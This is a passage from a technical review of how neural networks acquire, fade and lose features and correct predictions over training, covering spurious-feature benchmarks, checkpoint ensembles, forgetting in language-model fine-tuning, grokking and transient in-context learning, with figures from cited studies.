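| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 90.7% | 68.5% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| CelebA, GroupDRO | 90.6% | 66.3% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, reweighted groups | 83.7% | 49.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| CivilComments, GroupDRO | 80.4% | 70.6% | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| CivilComments, reweighted classes | 78.9% | 63.4% | 76.9% | 78.5% |

The last checkpoints are 10 to 35 points worse than the early ones when each uses its own readout, but new readouts remove most of the gap and make the last checkpoint better on CivilComments. The early checkpoint had the better representation in six of the eleven such comparisons, and the last checkpoint in the other five. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that late training may shift weight towards spurious features while preserving the core features in the representation.

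The largest exception is CelebA with reweighted groups, where about an eighth of the gap remained after refitting. The representation of hair colour may have deteriorated, but the result could also be partly chance, because the test set contains only 180 blond men. If they were the worst group, a 4.4-point difference would amount to about eight people. GroupDRO's representation also got somewhat worse during training on Waterbirds, though far less than the model's own accuracy did.

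The procedure may also hide some fading. It rescales every activation to the same spread before fitting the readout, so a feature with a neuron to itself could shrink a hundredfold and the rescaling would restore it completely. In the bird calculation, this would move a feature from the bottom row of the table back to the top. Rescaling cannot restore a feature that shares its neurons with a stronger one. The flat curves are therefore good evidence against erasure but weaker evidence against fading.

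### Retraining with few labels

Balancing the groups requires knowing which group each held-out example belongs to. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) found that balancing only the classes often works nearly as well. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, class balancing achieved 94% of the worst-group accuracy achieved by full group balancing. The gap was largest on CelebA, at 73.7% against 87.0%, and MultiNLI, at 64.7% against 70.8%.

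On CivilComments, refitting the readout helped much more when it used examples the network had not trained on. Class-balanced ERM scored 60.2% in the worst group. Refitting the readout on the same training examples raised this only to 61.9%, whereas holding back part of the training set and refitting on that part raised it to 77.9%. Both parts had the same imbalance between groups, and LaBonte and colleagues leave open why the method works. The network may have memorised the minority examples it trained on, which would leave the old readout no errors to learn from. On MultiNLI, holding data back lowered the score from 67.4% to 63.0%, probably because ERM needed those examples.

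Their second method runs unlabelled held-out examples through both an early-stopped checkpoint and the final network, selects those on which the two disagree most, obtains their labels and uses them to adjust the final network's last layer. Minority examples are common among the disagreements. The method sometimes needed as few as 20 new labels, plus a small set with group labels for choosing the settings. It reached 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI.

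Other methods look for examples that an early-stopped network gets wrong, assuming that networks rely most on the spurious feature early in training. LaBonte and colleagues found the opposite on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell as ERM training continued. Disagreement between an early and a later checkpoint is useful in either case, because it only requires them to rely on the spurious feature to different degrees. LaBonte and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that disagreement is greater on minority examples. The proof assumes that both checkpoints have the same features and differ only in how the readout weights them. Izmailov and colleagues' results with refitted readouts support this assumption as an approximation.

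### Ten thousand visual concepts in one run

Benchmarks with one core and one spurious feature can miss broader shifts in which features a network uses. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) examined a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. They used an algorithm that describes each image's activations as a sum of a few features, each a direction from a dictionary of 10,000, or about five for every neuron in the layer before the readout. Some features respond to grass or sky, others to whiskers or insect legs.

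They defined a feature's complexity by how late in the network it becomes readable. At each layer, a linear probe tries to predict the feature's final value, and the complexity is

1 − the average probe score over all layers

If a probe could predict a colour feature with a score of 0.9 at every layer, its complexity would be 0.1. A whisker feature that scored 0 at nine layers and 1 at the tenth would have a complexity of 0.9.

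A feature's importance for a class is the average size of its contribution to that class's score. Only the readout lies between these features and the class scores, so the contribution is the feature's strength times the readout's weight on its direction.

Fel and colleagues found that important features were spread over all levels of complexity after the first epoch. By epoch 90, simple features contributed most and complex ones generally contributed little. If simplicity bias only meant learning easy things first, one would expect the preference for simple features to be strongest at the start.

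This is a change in how much the network relies on the features, because importance depends on the weights in the readout. The algorithm found the complex features in the network's final representation, so training had not erased them. Complex features tended to become decodable later in training than simple ones, with a correlation of about 0.5 between complexity and the time needed.

The important features may also have become simpler without being replaced. Among the top 1% of features by importance, average complexity fell over training, and Fel and colleagues suggest that the network learned to compute its most useful features in earlier layers. For example, a beak detector that was at first readable only in the final layers might later be readable in the middle layers. It would then count as simple, although the network still relied on beaks. Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of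 features at each epoch for this comparison, so they could not track whether any one feature went from important to unimportant.

Fel and colleagues traced the final features backwards by fitting new probes to each earlier epoch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, explains that new probes are necessary because features move during training, so a probe from one checkpoint degrades on another. But a search that starts from the last epoch can find only features that survived until then. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) measured the share of features in one small language model that peaked early and then decayed. The share was 24.1% when the dictionary covered checkpoints from near the start of training, and 0.02% when it left those checkpoints out. Fel and colleagues' backward search could have missed early features in the same way.

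### Why one run may not keep redundant features

A network that keeps what its task requires may still discard features that would be useful for other tasks. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2023) argue that nothing in a single training run pushes the network to learn features that do not further improve its performance.

In their argument, one representation contains all the information in another if adding the second to the first does not lower the loss of the best linear readout. If two runs both reach the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, combining their representations cannot lower it further, so each representation contains all the information in the other. This holds only for the training distribution. One run may recognise ducks by their bills and another by their feet, and either would be enough on ordinary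 photographs. Only the first would work on photographs of swimming ducks, where the feet are under water.

A network that already uses bills gains little from detecting feet too, so a feature for feet may appear by chance during training and then disappear. Weight decay makes its disappearance more likely. Zhang and Bottou's concern is close to the mechanism in *Gradient Starvation*, but they focus on features that the network finds and then fails to keep.

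One test of the argument used several ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with the same settings but different random seeds. Their representations were concatenated, and a single linear readout was fitted to the result for a new task, identifying plant and animal species in the iNaturalist dataset.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| One wide network, 16 times as many weights | 78.5% | 38.7% |
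| Four ResNet-50s joined and trained together | 75.6% | 41.9% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately, then joined | 78.2% | 46.6% |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately, then joined | 78.4% | 49.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from training the networks separately. When four networks were trained together, one accounted for nearly all of their joint performance, because the others had little left to add. The separately trained networks must have learned different features, and those differences mattered much more for classifying species than for ImageNet. A similar gain appeared on tumour images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Accuracy rose from 66.6% to 76.5% when training started from twenty joined networks instead of one, with settings tuned only on the training hospitals.

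These comparisons show that one run lacks features that another learned, but they don't show that either run had a feature and lost it. Zhang and Bottou come closer to showing such a loss, using five snapshots from a single ResNet-18 run. They joined the snapshots' representations and used them to learn new categories from one or five examples each. The joined snapshots did about as well as five separate runs and substantially better than the best single snapshot. Zhang and Bottou conclude that the network learned diverse features and then lost them.

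That is the most direct evidence here of loss within one run, but it has other possible explanations. Joining five noisy versions of the same feature averages out some of the noise, which helps a lot when there are few examples to learn from. A feature might also have faded in the last snapshot without disappearing. The run used an unusually large learning rate, which keeps the weights moving and makes the snapshots differ more than they would late in an ordinary run. Comparing the joined snapshots with the last one alone, using plenty of labelled data, would distinguish lost features from faded ones.

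More recently, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measured a drop in decodability with probes refitted at every snapshot. A language model was first trained with an additional loss that made certain information easy to read from its activations, then trained for 2,000 more steps without that loss. On one measure, decodability ended at 0.15, even though the new text came from the same source as the old. The drop was similar on text from a different source, where applying the additional loss at every tenth step kept the same measure at 0.89. Information that was no longer useful for the objective disappeared quickly, as Zhang and Bottou would predict. However, removing the additional loss changed the objective, so this is not forgetting on a fixed task.

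### Neural collapse and transfer

Zhang and Bottou suggest that very long training makes a representation poorer in a more systematic way, and cite neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. In neural collapse, the activations for all training examples of a class draw together until they are nearly identical, and the class averages end up equally far apart. With K classes, a fully collapsed representation varies in only K − 1 directions, which means nine for ten classes and one for the two classes of waterbirds and landbirds.

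Collapse would remove differences within a class. If a network collapsed every waterbird to a single point, no readout could distinguish a duck from a gull. The network could still keep the feature that separates waterbirds from landbirds, because the collapsed representation has to separate the classes. Collapse is therefore a plausible cause of poorer transfer to new tasks, but it doesn't explain why a network would come to rely more on the background than on the bird.

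Collapse on training images also need not extend to new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained large gains from a new readout after 100 epochs, which suggests that the Waterbirds networks still represented birds and backgrounds in separate directions. If the networks had represented each new photograph by a single number, a new readout could have done little more than move the threshold between the classes.

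Zhang and Bottou compared transfer with and without weight decay, which they expect to remove redundant features, but they did not measure collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then fitted a new readout for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. They also trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted a new readout for CIFAR-10.

| Training task, then new task | Weight decay | Accuracy on training task | Accuracy on new task |
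|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | None | 91.4% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 94.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | None | 70.4% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 76.8% | 75.9% |

In both directions, weight decay improved performance on the original task and harmed it on the new one. The harm was much greater when the original task had only ten classes, as one would expect if training discards distinctions within classes, since a network trained on a hundred classes has to keep more of those distinctions. Choosing between these networks by validation accuracy on the original task would select the one that transfers worse. The networks come from separate runs with different settings, so the comparison does not show whether an earlier checkpoint from the run with weight decay would have transferred better.

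## Correct predictions lost between epochs

Recording a network's answers during training and counting how many correct ones it later loses is easier than probing the network at every checkpoint. Toneva and colleagues did this for training images in 2018. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the images were "unforgettable", meaning that in all five runs the network never got them wrong after first getting them right. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, only 31.3% were unforgettable.

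The most forgotten photographs tended to be atypical, such as a truck on a brown background. When Toneva and colleagues gave a fifth of the photographs random labels, none of the mislabelled ones was unforgettable. The number of times each photograph was forgotten had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs with different random seeds. To check whether chance could explain the forgetting, they shuffled the gradients from a real run and used them as random updates. The network then forgot each photograph at most twice, and usually less than once.

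Some images are easier to forget than others. But a high forgetting count is a sign of oscillation, since the network must relearn an image before it can forget it again. Each training image is also used once per epoch, which can correct the error. Held-out images get no such correction, so losing correct predictions on them matters more.

### Test images that end up wrong

Stern and Weinshall (2024), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, compared the answers at each epoch e with those at the end of training. Their forget fraction, F, is the share of test images that the network gets right at epoch e and wrong at the end. L is the share that it gets wrong at epoch e and right at the end. Images with the same result both times cancel out, so

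final accuracy = accuracy at epoch e + L − F

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78% between two epochs while 6% of all images go from correct to incorrect, then 14% must have gone from incorrect to correct. The accuracy curve shows only the net gain of 8 points, so it can rise throughout training even if the network permanently stops classifying some images correctly.

Every network that Stern and Weinshall trained on standard image sets, including convolutional networks and transformers, misclassified some test images it had classified correctly earlier in training. Across three sizes of one ImageNet network, F increased with size, although the final accuracies were within half a point of one another. F was also much larger when a ResNet-18 was trained on only a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set. Stern and Weinshall describe the losses as a local form of overfitting because overfitting should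 be worse with a larger network or less training data.

When many training labels are wrong, test accuracy rises, dips while the network memorises the wrong labels, and then rises again. Most of the test images gained in the second rise were ones the network had also got wrong before the dip, and many of the images lost in the dip were still misclassified afterwards. Most of the training images that still had a high loss during the second rise were correctly labelled, so the network was probably learning difficult but genuine patterns while keeping its memorised errors.

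### How much loss chance would produce

Suppose that a fifth of the test images lie so close to the decision boundary that the network classifies each one correctly at a random half of the epochs. Between any two epochs, a quarter of these images go from right to wrong and another quarter go from wrong to right. F and L are then both 5 points, even though accuracy hasn't changed and the network has lost no knowledge. An F of 6 points could therefore come almost entirely from these random changes.

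Stern and Weinshall give two reasons to think that these losses aren't just random flicker between right and wrong answers. Many of the images that ended up wrong had been right for more than a quarter of training, and the last epochs at which such images were right bunched together within a span of about 50. The first reason is weak, because an image that is right at a random 30% of epochs would also qualify. The second is better, because such an image has only a 3% chance of being wrong ten times in a row, so steady flicker would put nearly all of the last correct answers close to the end of the run. However, the learning rate in their CIFAR-100 runs fell gradually towards zero, which would slow the flicker and leave borderline images stuck as either right or wrong. This could also make the last correct answers bunch together.

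A lasting loss need not involve chance or the loss of a feature. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, analyse linear networks, in which each direction of the data approaches its final weight at its own speed. Take a test image to which a fast direction finally contributes +1 and a slow one −1.5. If the weights start at zero and the gaps to their final values shrink by 10% and 1% per step, the image's score after n steps is

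(1 − 0.9ⁿ) − 1.5(1 − 0.99ⁿ)

The score is 0.51 after 10 steps, 0.05 after 100 and −0.30 after 200, so the answer changes from right to wrong and stays wrong. The network still has the first feature, but it has added a second one that helps on average and lowers the score on this image.

### Averaging the outputs of several checkpoints

If late training discards useful knowledge, earlier checkpoints should be able to correct some of the final network's errors. Stern and Weinshall built an ensemble on this idea. They find the epoch with the largest F on validation data, average the network's output probabilities at that epoch and its two neighbours, and mix the result with the final network's probabilities. They choose the mixing proportions by validation accuracy. They then look for the checkpoint that best corrects the remaining errors and repeat the procedure until it stops helping.

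On ImageNet this raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 points, depending on the network. The 2025 paper compares the method with an early-stopped network and with an ensemble of separately trained networks, which costs several times as much to train:

| Training data | Single network, stopped early | Checkpoints from one run | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.9% | 79.4% | 82.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 65.3% | 68.3% | 71.9% |
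| TinyImageNet, 40% of labels changed at random | 49.8% | 55.7% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% of labels changed by a fixed rule | 67.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% of labels changed by a fixed rule | 50.0% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

The gains on clean data are weak evidence of forgetting, because averaging any models that make different errors cancels some of those errors. Averaging the separate networks gave a larger gain without using any earlier checkpoints. In the 2024 experiments, checkpoints taken at equal intervals also did about as well as those chosen by their forget fraction, with 79.2% against 79.1% on CIFAR-100 and 68.2% against 68.5% on TinyImageNet.

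The last two rows are more informative because their wrong labels follow a fixed rule. For example, some images of one class are all relabelled as one other class. Separate networks probably all memorise the same rule, so averaging them leaves much of the error. Checkpoints saved before the networks memorised the rule still predict the right labels. This is good evidence that late training overwrote correct predictions, though only when a large share of the labels is systematically wrong.

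### Training a network on its own earlier answers

An ensemble runs several networks for every prediction. Stern and colleagues avoided this with distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities. The distilled network scored 80.3% on clean CIFAR-100, slightly better than the ensemble.

*VISTA* (Corn and Weinshall, 2026) does the distillation during the original run. After each epoch, it ranks all checkpoints so far by validation accuracy and weights each in proportion to the number of validation images it gets right that every higher-ranked checkpoint got wrong. If the best checkpoint is right on 780 of 1,000 images, the second adds 40 that the best one missed, and the third adds 10 more, their weights are 780/830, 40/830 and 10/830, or about 94%, 5% and 1%. The target for the next epoch combines the weighted average of the checkpoints' predictions on the training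 images with the original labels. The average's share of the target rises from zero at the start of training to 73% halfway through and 100% at the end.

Compared with an early-stopped network, VISTA raised accuracy from 78.7% to 80.3% on clean CIFAR-100 and from 65.4% to 68.9% on TinyImageNet. With 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels changed by a fixed rule, it raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.2%. Markedly fewer of the images classified correctly at mid-training were also misclassified at the end.

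Much of VISTA's gain on data with wrong labels may come from phasing those labels out. An older method, which replaces labels with a running average of the network's predictions and ignores validation coverage, reached 63.3% in the same test. On clean data that method did worse than ordinary training, so VISTA's choice of checkpoints may matter more there. However, VISTA gives a checkpoint full credit for a validation image that it alone got right by luck.

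### Early layers from one epoch, late layers from another

A network's outputs alone can't show which layers caused it to lose a correct prediction. In *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025) joined the early layers of a ResNet-20 from one epoch to its late layers from another. On CIFAR-10 training images, the late layers from epoch 300 reached over 98% accuracy with early layers from any epoch after about 150. The late layers from epoch 1,000 did progressively worse with early layers from older epochs, going back to epoch 300. They conclude that later networks progressively forget features learned earlier.

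A mismatch between the layers would give the same result. If two neurons in the early half swapped roles during training, the representation would contain the same information, but late layers adapted to the new arrangement would process the old one incorrectly. The old early layers had supported accurate predictions with the late layers from the same epoch, so the features were present in the combined network, but the newer late layers were less able to use them. Masip and colleagues describe this as readout misalignment. To find out whether the newest early layers had lost anything, one would have to retrain the late layers on the early layers from both epochs and compare the results. Ruan and colleagues retrained late layers on early layers fixed at later checkpoints, which lowered accuracy, but they do not compare this with retraining on older early layers.

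### Problems that language models solve and then miss

Language models also lose correct answers during fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining on text. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on mathematics problems and tested eight checkpoints from each run. Some runs used worked solutions, and others used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. After reinforcement learning, one model with 7 billion weights solved 73.8% of 500 mathematics problems. Across its checkpoints, 89.6% of the problems were solved by at least one, so the final model missed 15.8% that an earlier checkpoint had solved.

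Across three tests, this share ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. By the paper's definition, these are shares of all questions, although the abstract describes them as shares of the final errors. The highest values come from GPQA, a science test with four options per question. The model that "forgot" 56.1% of GPQA scored 25.3% at the end, about what guessing would give. A model that guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints would get 65% of the questions right at least once but wrong at the last checkpoint.

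Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a correction for two checkpoints. If a model scores a before training and b after it on questions with k options, the loss expected from guessing is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

The first factor estimates how many correct answers were lucky guesses, because a guesser gets one right for every k − 1 wrong. Li and colleagues report that one model went from 35.4% to 36.9% on GPQA while losing 15.7% of the questions. Under the formula, guessing accounts for 13.6 points of that loss, leaving about 2. After this correction, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting across nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods. Their comparisons span whole stages of training, in which the data change, so they resemble continual learning more than one long run.

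The formula doesn't cover problems with open-ended answers, where lucky guesses are rare but a model with borderline reasoning can still switch between right and wrong answers. For these problems, Li and colleagues drew 64 answers each, either all from the final checkpoint or spread over all eight checkpoints. On a 2024 mathematics competition, spreading the answers raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points. Spreading them would make no difference if every checkpoint had the same chance of solving each problem, so the checkpoints must differ in which problems they can solve. However, the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about six problems.

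*Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 checkpoints of a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search tool. The last checkpoint answered 2,808 validation questions correctly, but 4,553 were answered correctly by at least three checkpoints. Requiring three correct answers excludes questions that only one checkpoint got right by luck, but it is a weak test with 100 checkpoints. If each checkpoint had an independent 5% chance of answering a question correctly, at least three would do so 88% of the time.

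They also trained the model further from the checkpoint with the best validation score, using earlier checkpoints as teachers. They chose teachers that solved many of the questions the model currently missed, and the model learned from a teacher only where the teacher did better. Average accuracy on seven test sets rose by 2.6 to 7.4 points for three models. The test questions weren't used to choose the teachers, so the old checkpoints contained something useful, though this doesn't show that the model had once known it and lost it.

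*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why reinforcement learning might cause a model to fail problems it had previously solved. The method they studied compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. When every answer is correct, none is above average, so the problem contributes no gradient while training on other problems keeps changing the weights.

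They sampled new answers to problems the model had always answered correctly, and in 269 of 1,275 such reviews (21%), some of the new answers were wrong. Chance could explain all of these errors, because a model with a constant 97% success rate would make at least one error in 22% of reviews with eight answers per problem, their usual number. A controlled comparison gives better evidence. Starting from one checkpoint, they reviewed the same problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps, and the advantage of early review grew with the delay. That could reflect the benefit of extra practice as well as a decline without it. Devoting about 2% of training to reviews raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.1%.

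### Solutions the model no longer starts

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives the clearest case of lasting loss. Zhou and Li trained a model with 3 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Between steps 50 and 275, the share of the model's answers that were correct rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 answers fell from 60% to 39%.

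At step 275, the model still solved 58 of the problems it had solved at step 50 and had lost the other 33. With 320 answers per problem, it solved no new ones. If the changes were due to chance, it would have gained some problems as well as losing some. Zhou and Li then drew 2,048 answers to each lost problem from the later checkpoint, and all of them were wrong. Even if the model had a 1 in 320 chance of answering a problem correctly on each attempt, the chance of getting 2,048 wrong answers would be less than 0.2%.

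Yet the model could still do much of the arithmetic in solutions it had stopped starting. When Zhou and Li inserted a workable first number and operation, such as "4 ×", into its failed attempts at the lost problems, it completed 17.6% of these attempts correctly. They also found 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but not in any of 320 answers at step 275. Given these openings, it reached a solution 53% of the time at step 275, about as often as at step 50 (48%).

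Reinforcement learning encourages this narrowing because the model learns only from answers it writes, so an opening it stops using gets no further reward. A model given supervised training on several solutions per problem found 71% of all valid solutions, compared with 27% for a model at the end of reinforcement learning, but its success rate per answer was lower (33% against 43%).

The best checkpoint therefore depends on how many answers the user can check. On 100 Countdown problems, splitting 64 answers between the checkpoints at steps 50 and 275 raised the share of valid solutions found from 11% to 21%, but lowered the share of answers that were correct from 28% to 16%.

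## Small transformers that gain or lose a general solution

In the Countdown experiment, the model could still finish solutions that it no longer started. Researchers can more easily study why a network switches methods when they know in advance which methods would work, so several groups have trained small transformers on artificial tasks.

A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. It reads a sequence of items, such as words or symbols, and its attention heads let each position gather information from earlier positions. Transformers can learn in context, which means inferring a task from examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. For instance, given a few French words with their English translations, a language model will translate the next French word.

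In experiments, small transformers have both gained and lost general solutions as training continued. In grokking, a network memorises its training set and learns the general rule only much later. In transient in-context learning, a network first learns a general method and later replaces it with one tied to the tasks in its training data.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn the structure from the equations alone. For division, they trained it on half of the 9,312 equations. It answered nearly all of these correctly within 1,000 steps but showed almost no ability to answer the others until about step 100,000. It took around a million steps to answer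 nearly all of the held-out half correctly.

The loss on held-out equations rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell. Stopping training when that loss began to rise would have left a network that had only memorised its training data. Something similar can happen with photographs. In Liang and Li (2025), *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, a ResNet scored 73.7% on CIFAR-10 test images at the early-stopped checkpoint and 80.7% at a much later one.

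*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to competition between two circuits, which are mechanisms inside the network that produce answers. One memorises the training equations, and the other, the general circuit, computes the rule. Both fit the training data, but the memorising circuit develops faster. The general circuit is more efficient because it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights, so training with weight decay can strengthen it once it starts to form and weaken the memorising circuit.

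This advantage depends on the amount of data, because a memorising circuit needs larger weights for every additional equation, while a circuit that computes the rule does not. If memorising required one unit of squared weights per equation and computing the rule required 2,000 units in total, weight decay would favour memorising for fewer than 2,000 equations and computing the rule for more than 2,000.

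Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network could also lose the rule. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 until test accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a subset of the same equations. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to almost zero, which they call "ungrokking". The strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, as they had also predicted. The subset included nothing new, but removing equations changed the task, so this isn't forgetting on a fixed training set.

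The explanation is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' division run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, though more weakly. Nor does grokking require a transformer or an arithmetic task. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*, which explains grokking by the overall size of the weights. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it even in linear regression, which has no competing circuits.

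### Losing the rule on the same data

A network can also lose a general solution it learned by grokking, even when its training set doesn't change. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They also trained a transformer on modular addition, and its test accuracy fell to chance. They call this collapse "anti-grokking".

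Prakash and Martin's evidence about the cause of the collapse comes from the weights. In the digit network, the strongest pattern in the first layer was a smooth ring at peak accuracy and later resembled an 8, which suggests the layer had begun to match particular training images. They also shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and looked for directions that were still unusually strong. These "correlation traps" appeared only in the late phase. They also appeared in a run with weight decay, where test accuracy fell only slightly, so a trap alone is not enough to cause the collapse.

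Here the network clearly got worse with longer training on fixed data, and a held-out set would reveal the decline. It is unknown whether the useful features disappeared or other features outweighed them, because accuracy and weight statistics can't distinguish the two.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied a task that a network could solve in two ways. Each prompt contained eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight were other drawings of the ninth character, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels.

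To test for the first method, the researchers randomly relabelled the characters in each prompt as 0 or 1, which made memorised labels useless. In runs of up to 50 million steps, accuracy on this test rose well above the 50% expected from guessing and then declined, while the training loss kept falling throughout. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so it missed the decline.

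Adding layers did not prevent the decline. Widening the network or using more characters slowed it, and a small penalty on squared weights stopped it for as long as the runs lasted, although networks with that penalty memorised few labels. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains this too, since copying a label from the prompt is the more general method and weight decay should favour it. The 2023 paper points out that transience is, in this respect, the reverse of grokking.

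A follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), worked out what happens inside a two-layer transformer. Each prompt now had two labelled characters and one to label. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the network followed the prompt early in training. By the end, it gave the label it had memorised, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Otherwise, it did little better than guessing.

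The general method needs both layers. Heads in the first layer pass information about each character to the label that follows it. The second layer then copies the label whose character matches the new one. Later in training, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead, so a label no longer carries information about the character before it. The second layer still copies a label, but it now selects the one that the network associates with the new character.

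Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining layers from different checkpoints. When they gave earlier checkpoints the final second layer, the checkpoints behaved almost as they had originally, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behaviour stopped changing. In Ruan and colleagues' image networks, late layers worked badly with early layers from much older checkpoints, but this could have been because the layers were mismatched. In Singh and colleagues' network the layers remain compatible, so the change must be in the first layer's output.

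The two methods also help each other. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network made almost no progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when its second layer was copied from a network that had already switched to memorised labels. The memorised method therefore helps in-context learning emerge before eventually displacing it. But if the memorised method is already complete, in-context learning never appears.

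A simple mathematical model reproduces this sequence. Its loss is

(error of general method + μ) × (error of memorised method) + penalty for using both

The general method is faster to learn, and it persists if μ is zero because it can then bring the loss to zero. If μ is positive, some loss remains and the slower method eventually replaces the general one. In the character task, some loss probably remains because two drawings of the same character never match exactly. Singh and colleagues tested this by using the identical drawing in both places, and in-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one.

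### Two solutions to in-context regression

In-context regression allows a more exact comparison, because researchers can write down both solutions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers for which each prompt contains up to 15 examples of inputs x and outputs y, followed by a new x. Each y is a weighted sum of the eight numbers in x, plus noise, with weights that stay fixed within a prompt. A task is one set of weights. The training data use a limited number of tasks, each paired with many different inputs.

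The general solution is ridge regression, which fits the weights to the examples in the prompt and shrinks them slightly towards zero. It works for any task drawn from the same bell curve as the training tasks. The memorising solution averages the training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. This gives the lowest possible expected error on the training tasks but fails on new ones.

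In one dimension, a task is just a slope. Suppose that the training slopes are +1 and −1, the noise variance is 1, and every x in the prompt is 1. If S is the sum of the outputs in k examples, the two estimates of the slope are

ridge: S/(k + 1)

memorising: (eˢ − e⁻ˢ)/(eˢ + e⁻ˢ), with S as the exponent

The table shows both estimates when the noise happens to be zero, for a slope of 1, which is in the training data, and a slope of 0.5, which is not.

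| Examples in prompt | Ridge, true slope 1 | Memorising, true slope 1 | Ridge, true slope 0.5 | Memorising, true slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

On the familiar slope, the memorising estimate is better than ridge regardless of the number of examples. On the new slope, the memorising estimate is good after one example only by coincidence, and with more examples it converges on a wrong answer while ridge approaches the right one.

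Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on between one task and an unlimited number. They tracked how each network did on new tasks:

| Number of training tasks | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Went straight to the memorising solution |
| 6 to 8 | Moved slightly towards ridge, then memorised |
| 16 to 128 | Approached ridge, then memorised |
| 182 to 256 | Approached ridge, then ended between the two |
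| 362 or more | Approached ridge and stayed there |

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar dependence in another sequence task. Networks memorised when there were few tasks but went directly to the best general solution when there were many.

To explain the switch, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result from Bayesian statistics. After n training examples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the smallest value of

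n × loss + complexity × log n

As in Marty and colleagues' compression formula, the loss matters more relative to complexity as the number of examples, n, grows, so a complex but more accurate solution can become preferable to a simple one. For example, if memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but adds 50 to the complexity, it becomes preferable after about 55,000 examples. With more tasks, ridge regression comes closer to the best possible loss, so memorising gains less. If it lowered the loss by only 0.001, the switch would come after about 670,000 examples.

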